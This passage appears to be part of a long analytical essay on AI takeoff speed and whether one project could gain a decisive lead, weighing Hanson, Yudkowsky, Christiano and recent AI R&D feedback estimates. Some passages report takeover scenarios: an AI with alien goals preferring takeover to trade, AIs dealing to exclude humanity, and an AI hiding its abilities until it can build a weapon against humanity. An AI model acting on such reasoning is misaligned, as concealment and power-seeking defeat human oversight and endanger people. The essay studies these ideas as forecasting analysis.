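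Yudkowsky answered by calculating how mutations spread. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If later improvements had brought only a 0.3% advantage, each would have had a 0.6% chance and taken about 7,700 generations to spread. Brain evolution would nearly have stopped, but it did not. This shows that later improvements still led to more children, but not that they greatly improved thinking. If people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, a tiny difference in ability could have made a big difference in the number of children. Yudkowsky accepted that such sexual selection would reduce what the evolutionary record implies for AI.

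He also argued that if returns to intelligence diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Many species are poisonous, for instance, but none has taken over by having better poison. This argument is weaker, because chimpanzees may have gained less from being clever in the way they lived, and close competitors can also disappear, as the Neanderthals did.

Evolving a human mind may also have been extremely improbable. The fact that it happened here doesn't rule this out, because on planets where intelligence never evolved there is nobody to notice. An analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom helps with this problem. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, all of which usually take much longer, the lucky few who succeed will on average have spent about an hour on each lock, even if some locks are ten times as hard as others. Extremely improbable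 steps toward intelligence should likewise be spread out over the billions of years of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans.

So the stretch from early hominids to humans looks fairly easy for natural selection. But the fossil record ends at the human level, so it contains no evidence about smarter minds. Yudkowsky saw no reason why improvement should suddenly get harder just above that level, and thought human reasoning could obviously be improved. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, however, requires gains to continue far beyond that level, and the argument that they would relies on judgement about what is likely.

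### Brain size and test scores

The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Yudkowsky thought that better algorithms account for most of the difference in ability, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so scaling up an ape's brain would not have taken millions of years. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%, and further thinking were worth little, selection would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concluded that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it.

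This shows the direction of the effect but not its size. It also counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough to get from an ape to a human. Larger heads make birth more difficult, which may explain why brains didn't grow further. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the benefit of extra size may also have levelled off.

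Among people today, brain size and intelligence test scores have a correlation of about 0.3. At that correlation, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score four or five IQ points above average, and brain size would account for about 9% of the variation in scores. This may overstate the effect of size, because children who eat well and avoid disease may grow larger brains and do better on tests for separate reasons. Yudkowsky noted that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive in science as an average person of his time, though his brain was apparently not even twice as large.

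Comparisons between living researchers have one advantage over economic history, which is that *q* varies while the stock of ideas is the same for everyone. If a few scientists produce most of the important results, *f* could be steep. But someone else might have made the same discovery a year later. In that case, a great scientist adds only the time saved to the growth of knowledge, which can be much less than their list of discoveries suggests.

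### Culture as a rival explanation

The best reason to distrust all inferences from apes to humans is that people, unlike chimpanzees, build on what earlier generations learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading defender of the view that human success owes more to this accumulated culture than to the cleverness of individuals. On that view, much of the gap between a human and a chimpanzee exists because the human inherits thousands of years of knowledge, while the chimpanzee must find out nearly everything for itself. In the equation, language mattered because it let *A* build up, not because it raised *f*(*q*). A species can learn to accumulate knowledge only once, so an AI that became cleverer than people would not repeat that gain.

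Yudkowsky took this objection seriously but replied that chimpanzees with their brains wired together would probably still never understand linear algebra, so knowledge and individual ability depend on each other. He also doubted that people are close to the limit of how well knowledge can be shared. People share it slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas AIs could copy a complete skill in one step.

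But perfect sharing might add less than the first imperfect sharing did. A thousand individuals who pass on a little of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. A thousand who share everything might still not outdo a hundred million who share a little. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than writing or speech. The comparison is hard because much else was changing in Europe when printing spread. The more the human advantage comes from culture, the less we can infer about *f* from that advantage. An AI's biggest gain may then come from sharing knowledge better, not from being individually smarter.

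These considerations led Yudkowsky to an informal ranking of ways to spend computing power on minds:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Speed beats quantity because thinking time lets one discovery build on another. He put size above quantity because a single processor can do anything that ten smaller ones with slow connections can do, while the reverse often isn't true. In favor of quality, he argued that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. He thought the same pattern held in computing, where modern chess algorithms on a ten-year-old computer beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one.

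Ranking speed above quantity is well supported, at least where researchers don't have to wait for equipment. Ranking quality above both depends heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees, which differ from humans in language and accumulated knowledge as well as brain design. That ranking could hold for large differences between minds but not for small ones, since ten good engineers can often replace one who is slightly better.

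### What AI research adds

AI researchers can observe what historians can't, because the quality of artificial minds changes from one year to the next. They can also ask what happens when *N* rises automatically with *A*. In AI research, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes this assumption, with the computing power for experiments held constant. The growth rate then becomes

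*g* = constant × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

so progress speeds up by itself if *a* is greater than *b*. This resembles the loop between population and ideas in Kremer's account of history, except that the new researchers arrive as soon as the chips run the better program and don't have to grow up first.

Crossing the threshold need not cause explosive progress at first. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 7% faster. After ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, progress is only twice as fast as at the start. If the values are swapped, it is half as fast. Better software can also improve each AI instead of increasing their number, and whoever runs the AIs can choose whichever helps more. So *a* greater than *b* is enough for acceleration but may not be necessary, because a steep *f* could produce acceleration even where adding more AIs would not.

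Estimates of *a*/*b* for software lie on both sides of one. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. A more cautious review, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), found a substantial chance that the ratio is above one in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include values below one. The data are poor because it is hard to count everyone whose ideas contributed to a field's progress. The estimates are also less independent than they seem, since Eth and Davidson and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* both rely heavily on the same 2024 study by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

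Cunningham and colleagues dropped the assumption that research effort rises in step with software efficiency and tried to measure the link. In their model, AI progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

return to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is *a*/*b*. They put it at about one, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. A 1% rise in effective computing power raises their measure of capability by about 6.5%. The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

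They then estimated the actual gain. Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point. To meet the condition, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. Multiplying the three factors gives a little under 0.6, so the feedback would die away if people and chips stopped increasing. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, which would make the feedback weaker. But they also expected the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

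The result is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency has been growing. The table shows what their method gives for each estimate, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
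| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which shows that reasonable choices of input can lead to opposite conclusions. This result is not a reason to believe that such acceleration has begun. Research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

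The same model contains an early attempt to measure *f* for machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe the labour of AI researchers as

*C*^*γ* × *K*

where *C* is capability, *K* is the computing power that runs them, and *γ* measures how much a better AI is worth compared with more copies. Research from 2023 implies a *γ* of 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is worth about as much as 16 to 35% more copies. The 16 points between the two Claude models would then be worth between 11 and 120 times as many copies, which supports Yudkowsky's view that quality is worth far more than quantity. But the formula assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower quality, and his example of the chimpanzees was meant to deny exactly that. The estimate also combines two studies that used different tasks and older models, so it may not apply to current ones.

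A better AI speeds up research only to the extent that research depends on AI. In the model, the gain in research per index point is *γ* multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AIs. With *γ* at 0.3, that share would have to be more than half for the gain to exceed the 15% threshold. With *γ* at 0.15, even spending everything on running AIs would not quite be enough. Companies don't publish the share, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

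Bottlenecks could end an acceleration after it had started. Suppose a program has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the whole program would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Narrow abilities could accelerate for some time while the economy grew at its usual pace, which would be a limited intelligence explosion but not what an economic historian would recognize as a new growth mode.

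*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one for neutrons in a reactor. This number measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, AI development can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid below it. A fast or steady trend is therefore poor evidence of whether AI progress is amplifying itself.

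In a note for METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They said the most uncertain link in the model was the effect of AI capability on the speed of software progress, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That link is where *f* enters the calculation, and companies could measure it more directly than anyone can from history. For example, they could give randomly chosen research teams a better model and compare how much the teams with and without it achieve.

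## Whether a sudden change for the world means a sudden lead for one project

If AI starts to speed up its own development, this could happen inside one company or across the whole industry. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about this question. Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one hand-coded system below 1%, while Yudkowsky, by Hanson's account, put it above 10%. Hanson also expected the economy to grow much faster, but with many people and firms taking part.

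What people should do beforehand depends on who is right. If one system will end up far ahead of everyone else, the future depends on that system's goals, so its designers have to get them right before the takeoff. If thousands of firms advance together, laws, contracts and competition may continue to restrain them.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began with an imaginary company in *Fund UberTool?*, a post from November 2008. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a better version of one tool helps to improve a second, which then helps to improve the first. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly.

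His company, UberTool, believes it has found a set of tools that will improve one another exceptionally well. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use each version to build the next, until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that a venture capitalist might invest even if the chance of success were tiny. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that there was even a tiny chance.

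Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the arrival of human brains, and that farming was too low a standard. He would also be suspicious if it talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who expected to take over the world wouldn't talk like that.

How absurd the plan is depends on how much faster UberTool grows than everyone else, and for how long. Suppose it starts at a millionth of the size of the rest of the economy. If it grows by 20% a year while the rest grows by 5%, it catches up in about a century. If it doubles every month while the rest stands still, it catches up in 20 months. In both cases the company must also stop others from copying whatever makes it grow faster.

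The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he then led a skilled team that tried to build them. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the idea behind the web. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought that if a small group could do that with a head start in a powerful technology, Engelbart's team should have had a decent chance.

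Engelbart's team came nowhere near this. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. In *Friendly Teams*, he doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to succeed where UberTool would fail.

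Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had failed because his team controlled too little of the feedback loop. A better text editor helped its programmers a little, but it did not make them smarter, and other companies still made their computers. The mouse eventually spread across the world as part of ordinary economic growth. Yudkowsky argued that to pull far ahead of the rest, a group must control as much as possible of what drives its progress. Otherwise each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement, and the process dies down, as a reactor does when too few neutrons cause new fissions.

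This is a reasonable explanation of Engelbart's failure, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about small insights. An AI that could rewrite its own code would still need many small discoveries, though it would have a tighter feedback loop than Engelbart's programmers did. A sudden lead would depend on whether it could make those discoveries faster than the rest of the world combined.

### What widens or narrows a lead

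In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson asked what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead when several firms are designing, say, the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He expected larger gaps when:

- the firms start with very different resources, or winning one round helps a firm to win the next;
- whoever first grabs a valuable resource can hold it cheaply;
- quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

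He expected smaller gaps when firms buy parts from one another, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. Leaked information also narrows a lead, especially if competitors share standards, because they can then use a rival's idea more easily. Gaps might also be smaller if firms own shares in one another or each find a different niche.

Hanson applied the list to past transitions. The origin of life produced the largest gap between competitors, since our form of life seems to have left no trace of any other. The gaps produced by farming and industry were much smaller. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and that this boded well for the next transition.

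Industry fits this account better than farming does, since Britain's neighbours stayed fairly close behind it. Farming often spread because farmers moved in, as in southern Scandinavia, and Hanson himself writes that "farmers displaced hunters". Farmers could learn from one another, so no single village kept the gains to itself, but many foragers got none of them. Information can therefore leak freely among people who have adopted a new way of life while those outside it lose nearly everything.

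Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. Of these, he cared most about "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A farmer's surplus grain can feed more children, but they take years to grow up, whereas an AI that finds a better way to search for designs can use it at once to look for the next improvement. He thought this factor, together with the advantage that earlier gains give to later ones, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

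Hanson wasn't sure he understood the new factor, and he saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams do. One difficulty is that the factor affects followers as well as leaders. If every project can turn its output into input equally quickly, the last may improve as fast as the first. Rapid feedback produces a lasting lead only if followers can't copy the leader, or if a small initial gap grows faster than they can close it.

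### The first replicator and the first human brains

Yudkowsky considered the origin of life, which he described in *The First World Takeover*, the clearest example of a local takeover. The first self-copying molecule could not exchange improvements with anything else, because nothing else was searching for better designs, and all known life descends from it.

This precedent is incomplete because an AI project would compete with other projects and with several billion people who already look for improvements and sell them to one another.

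Human brains are a better precedent, because they gave humans enormous power over chimpanzees, close relatives with broadly similar brains. A small difference in design can therefore lead to an enormous difference in power. In the dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky's sceptic argues that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas, because they share 95% of their genes with humans. The sceptic adds that even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, humans should still trade with them, because both sides can gain. The believer replies, correctly, that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything it could offer in return.

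Hanson explained the gap by the barrier between species. When the ancestors of humans happened on an important change to the brain, they had no real way to pass it to chimpanzees, so it could spread only as humans multiplied. Among humans, an innovation can also spread by imitation and conversation. Differences of language and culture slow this down, but enough still spreads to limit the inventor's lead. Hanson therefore wanted to know what would keep one AI's discoveries from reaching the others. He later said he expected worldwide jumps unless the new barriers to sharing resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees more than those in farming and industry.

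Humans also took at least hundreds of thousands of years to pull far ahead of chimpanzees, so even the most one-sided takeover since the origin of life was slow in absolute terms.

### Copying and trade among AIs

Yudkowsky gave several reasons in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* why an AI's discoveries might stay with it. In 2008, researchers' AI programs had very different designs. A researcher could download data such as records of chess games, but couldn't buy another program's learned knowledge for their own. Even two copies of one program would store the idea of an apple in different forms if they learned it separately. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to transfer. By the time AIs understood one another's code well enough to adapt it, he argued, they could do AI research themselves, and the fastest part of the takeoff might already have begun.

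The part of this argument that rests on the state of AI in 2008 is out of date. Many developers now use similar kinds of neural network, and they can start from a model that someone else has published or train their own on another model's answers. These are examples of the leaks and shared standards that Hanson listed.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons, which doesn't depend on how AIs are designed, is that a leader may not want to share. He imagined an AI with goals unlike ours that could gain 10 units of value by trading or 1,000 by taking over, and he expected it to take over. Hanson replied that this follows if such an AI, by definition, sees itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky still had to show how one AI could get so far ahead.

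Yudkowsky also argued that trade among AIs might not help people. A better algorithm would be useful to another program, but nobody could install it in a human brain. Several AIs could keep pace with one another and make a deal that excluded humanity. People could still lose control even if Hanson was right that no single project would pull ahead.

### Whether a leader could do without everyone else

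A project that depends on outside suppliers can't easily pull far ahead of them. In *Dreams of Autarky*, which draws on an essay from 1999, Hanson argued that futurists imagine far too much self-sufficiency. They picture independent colonies in space, though hardly anyone wants to build colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, he wrote, but small groups that trade remain far more capable. A local takeoff requires an area of technology that a small group can advance without help and that is powerful enough to give the group control of everything else.

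Yudkowsky accepted much of this for existing technology. He guessed that if someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because making more computers requires a whole chain of factories. But he thought that technology could bring the supply chain inside one project. His example in *Total Nano Domination* combined a machine that builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself, with emulated researchers running at 10,000 times human speed. A team one day ahead of its rivals would then have about 27 years of extra thinking time. Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in the scenario, but used it to show that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own research and manufacturing. He also allowed that the first team would get no special advantage if emulations arrived while computers were still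 slow.

He later distinguished three kinds of technology by what happens when competitors do or don't share:

| Path of the technology | If competitors keep their discoveries | If they share them | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates | None given |
| Fairly steep | One pulls ahead and dominates | The leader controls only a small part of the progress | Probably nanotechnology |
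| Has upward cliffs, or discoveries are hard to share | One dominates | One may still be able to take over after a further discovery | AI |

Expectations matter most in the middle row, where people who fear that one side will win everything may stop sharing and so cause the outcome they fear. Hanson worried that talk of a winner-take-all race could have this effect with almost any technology. Yudkowsky put AI in the bottom row, where one side may win everything even if people share. Hanson wanted a much better argument for treating AI as so different from every earlier technology. His objection is fair, because the table lists the possibilities but doesn't show which one applies to AI.

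### The leads that we can observe now

The measurements of today's AI industry that bear most directly on the dispute are how often the developer with the best model changes and how far the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best private ones. Frequent changes and a short lag would suggest that discoveries leak. In recent years OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have overtaken one another on widely used tests, and open models have repeatedly matched what private models could do some time earlier. AI companies also depend on outside investors and chip makers. So far this looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's.

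It can't settle what would happen under strong self-improvement, because people still do much of the work that drives progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Both men would expect a small lead under those conditions.

The same lag can also matter much more or much less depending on the speed of progress. Suppose a follower is always three months behind the leader on the same path, and their capabilities double at a steady rate.

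| Time to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| One year | 19% |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

This is a problem for Hanson too, since he expected the economy to double every week to a month. For inequality to stay moderate at that pace, competitors would have to copy one another within days or weeks, or the leader would have to depend on them so heavily that it couldn't grow much faster than they did. AIs might speed up copying along with everything else, but a rival that needed a new data centre would still have to wait for someone to build it.

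Published scores also cover only the models that developers let others test. A company following UberTool's plan would keep its best system for its own research, so rivals could neither measure it nor train on its answers. Outsiders would learn more by tracking how the gap between developers' models, including those used internally, changes as AI does more of their research. If the gap widened, that would support Yudkowsky. A steady gap would be weaker evidence for Hanson, because Yudkowsky expected little to happen until an AI passed a threshold.

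## Three uses of the industrial precedent in later takeoff arguments

Since 2008, writers on takeoff have used the industrial transition in three ways. Some cite it as proof that growth rates can jump. Others treat it as a model of gradual change, in which people can see a transformation coming before it is complete. More recent writers mostly set it aside and estimate the speed of takeoff from models in which AI and robots help build better AI and more robots. Because the same events have been used to support both sudden and gradual change, we need to ask how much each argument depends on them.

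### Proof that growth rates can jump

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with the history of economic growth. Bostrom measures the acceleration by how long humanity took to add enough output to support another million people at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took about a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and now it takes ninety minutes.

These figures exaggerate the acceleration because they count a fixed amount of growth, not a fixed proportion. Even an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year adds each new million subsistence incomes faster than the last, because it is getting bigger. Between 5000 BC and today, growth speeds up more than a millionfold on Bostrom's measure, but on the estimates he quotes from Hanson, the doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3, a factor of 144. Bostrom's chart of world output has a similar problem because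 it uses a linear scale. The line runs flat for thousands of years and then turns upward at a right angle, but a thousand years of steady 2% growth would also look flat and then steep, because the last century would account for 86% of the final height.

Bostrom calculated that another transition of similar size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. At the pace of the past fifty years, the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100. With doublings every two weeks, that growth would take ten weeks. Bostrom started from Hanson's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years rather than the actual one of about fifteen, so his two-week figure is less than half what it would otherwise be.

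However, Bostrom wrote that he placed little weight on this pattern, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth". Readers could easily give the pattern more weight than he did. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a summary for an online discussion of the book, lists the uneven growth record as a reason to find large changes in the growth rate plausible. AI Impacts' *Economic trends* makes a claim of similar strength, that historical growth "supports the possibility" of radical increases. A doubling time of two weeks is a more specific claim than two past transitions can support.

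Bostrom's later chapter on the speed of takeoff doesn't use the growth record in its central equation. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's post on that chapter, gives the equation as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In the equation, optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. If the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises as quickly. Neither quantity comes from economic history, so the equation does not depend on the Industrial Revolution having happened.

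In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak, partly on historical grounds. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware. The participant thought developers would have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Developers of language models have since done much of this, training them on a large part of the public internet long before the models could do a researcher's job. Without those gains, the main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a huge rise in effort. But the participant pointed out that the effort going into different projects rises all the time, and no project grows until it rivals the rest of the world in producing what it needs. This outside view uses ordinary projects as its reference class, not growth transitions.

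### The debate between Besiroglu and Clancy

The growth record has a bigger role in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. They debated whether AI that can do most or all of the work people do would cause "explosive growth", which Besiroglu defined as growth at least ten times as fast as the past century's average, lasting at least a decade. Income per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so ten years at 20% would raise income as much as about ninety years at 2%. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

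Besiroglu's short historical argument was that growth is much faster now than before the Industrial Revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than foragers, so an acceleration of roughly this size is "something of a historical norm". China, South Korea and several other economies also reached double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. He concluded only that nobody should treat explosive growth as nearly impossible from the start, and that the arguments for it should be judged on their merits.

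The record supports that conclusion, but it is a better precedent for the size of such an acceleration than for its pace. In DeLong's series, output took 109 years to double from 1700 and 13 years from 1950, so growth became about eight times as fast over two and a half centuries. A tenfold increase in the growth rate within one working life would be new. Countries catching up with richer ones have built factories and roads fast enough to grow by 10% a year, but they could adopt technology that others had already invented.

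Clancy accepted that growth had accelerated before, but replied that people don't usually attribute any of those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. He also pointed out that after the first industrial revolution, electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed the material world, yet American growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century. AI could therefore accelerate growth, as the first industrial revolution did, or be as transformative as those later technologies without accelerating it.

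To explain why growth had been so steady, Clancy described a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In the model, inventing something takes many tasks, and inventors can't skip any of them. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly, people still have to do the other half. If the displaced workers retrain, each remaining task has twice as many people and takes half as long, so invention becomes only twice as fast. Now suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, but each task also needs 1% more work each year because new ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% however long automation continues.

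The result depends on the 1% rate of automation. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year while difficulty kept rising by 1%, research would speed up by about 10% a year. Growth would reach 20% after about 24 years, when people were doing only 8% of the original tasks. It would take longer if faster progress also used up the easier ideas sooner. A century of steady growth is good evidence that automation has been slow in this sense, but it doesn't show how fast AI will automate the rest.

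Besiroglu expected AI to speed up economic growth quickly, because investors can expand computing power much faster than a population can grow. The computation used to train AI systems had risen about 100-million-fold in ten years. He also thought a partial bottleneck would matter less than Clancy supposed. He estimated that if machines could do 75% of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling every human input. Clancy answered that the 100-million-fold increase had not yet sped up economic growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", including regulation, scarce training data, and experiments that take time. Industries without these obstacles might progress explosively, but if people didn't want much more of their products, prices would fall and those industries would shrink to a small share of GDP. In industrial Britain, by contrast, cotton's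 share of the economy grew because buyers at home and abroad wanted far more cloth as its price fell.

Besiroglu also had an explanation for the century of steady growth. The growth models he favoured contain Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which is limited by how fast people can reproduce. Electricity and computers didn't remove that limit because they did not fully replace human workers. AI workers, however, could multiply as fast as firms build chips. The limit on reproduction would explain both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed, but it can't be the full explanation. Birth rates in rich countries fell during the twentieth century to far below what is biologically possible, so something else was slowing the loop.

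Besiroglu, then, used history to keep the question open and based most of his 65% on the growth models. By the end he recommended a figure anywhere between 25% and 75%. Clancy relied more on history, because the century of steady growth was his main evidence that the models left something out. He also distrusted any model applied far outside the conditions economists built it for. The same caution should apply to his use of the historical record, since no past technology could do most of what people do.

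### A model of gradual change

Christiano uses the same transition to argue that AI will transform the world through visible intermediate stages. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* predicts that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one, and in eight years before it doubles in two. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Someone who can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one last year, so transformative machines should have forerunners that people notice. Christiano also argues that technology has usually developed this way, citing precedents that include farming, industry, ships, computers and chess programs.

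If Christiano is right, people will see weaker AIs change the economy before the most dangerous ones exist. They could test those weaker systems and persuade governments to act, and they wouldn't have to solve every technical problem in advance. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The industrial transition fits Christiano's prediction, since world output never went from slow doublings to doublings four times as fast without an intermediate stage. But that leaves less time to prepare than the word "gradual" suggests. At the steepest point of the transition, around 1780, output doubled in about a third of the time the previous doubling had taken. If every doubling from now on shortened by that much, which in the past happened only at that point, doublings would take 15 years, then 5 years, then 20 months, then under 7 months. Christiano's prediction would still hold,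 but less than seven years after the last ordinary doubling ended, the economy would be doubling in a matter of months.

Alexander traces the gradual view back to Hanson, who he says expected AI to develop gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with inventions accumulating over decades or centuries. But in 2008 Hanson forecast a transition lasting a few years at most, and his objection was to the idea that one system would leap ahead of everyone else. Christiano's prediction is about the shape of the output curve, so someone could accept it and still expect one company to end up in control, or reject it and expect a sudden boom involving thousands of firms.

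Christiano and Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in late 2021. Yudkowsky objected, among other things, that economic output might not reflect AI progress. Regulators might keep imperfect products such as driverless cars off the market, so useful AI could exist for years without adding much to GDP. A capable AI might also hide its abilities. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. In both cases, AI progress could be smooth and people watching the economy would still have no warning.

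Yudkowsky also preferred other precedents, such as the atomic bomb, the first aeroplane and, above all, the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and guns. Christiano admitted that this case was awkward for him. He replied that natural selection had not been selecting chimpanzees for inventing things or accumulating knowledge, so small changes could bring enormous gains once it did. Alexander compares this to a firm that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their products useful from the start, so they should find large gains as soon as they become available.

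Yudkowsky accepted that the curve might look different when designers aim for general ability, but he denied that this made a smooth curve the likely outcome. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. Something similar could happen to an AI trained for narrower purposes.

Christiano's reply about selection defends the industrial comparison better than any similarity between growth curves does. It gives a causal reason why mill owners, who looked for whatever raised their output, are a better guide to AI companies than evolution is. Yudkowsky had demanded this kind of causal reasoning in the 2008 exchange. The reply also suggests that the comparison would fail if general ability appeared as a by-product of training for something else.

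Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about self-improvement in a similar way. Christiano argued that developers would have AI that is mediocre at improving itself before they had AI that is very good at it. He saw AI as one more step in millennia of hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons will have nearly vanished after ten thousand generations, but if each leads to 1.001, there will be about 22 million. He added that the mediocre AI might come five days before the very good one, not five years.

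AI that is mediocre at improving AI has existed for years. In 2022, Alexander pointed to Codex, which helps researchers write programs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration. Christiano was right that such forerunners would exist, but Yudkowsky could reply that the feedback has not yet passed its threshold. As Alexander notes, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until a sudden catastrophe, so their forecasts look the same until the catastrophe happens. The industrial record can't show which forecast is right, because nothing in it crossed a threshold of this kind.

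### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if he didn't think money and benchmark scores captured the effects that matter. Industrial history suggests political control. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and parts of the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Steam-powered industry did not yet exist, and the big rise in world output was still more than a century away. Anyone who waited for that rise before concluding that power was shifting would have been too late to do much about it. AI could likewise give its owners, or the AI itself, political or military power before most firms had adopted it, because winning over a government may take less time than rebuilding the world's factories.

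The example is weaker if growth was already unusual by 1700, and in Britain it was. On Angus Maddison's estimates, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew as follows:

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 2 million to 3.9 million | 0.14% |
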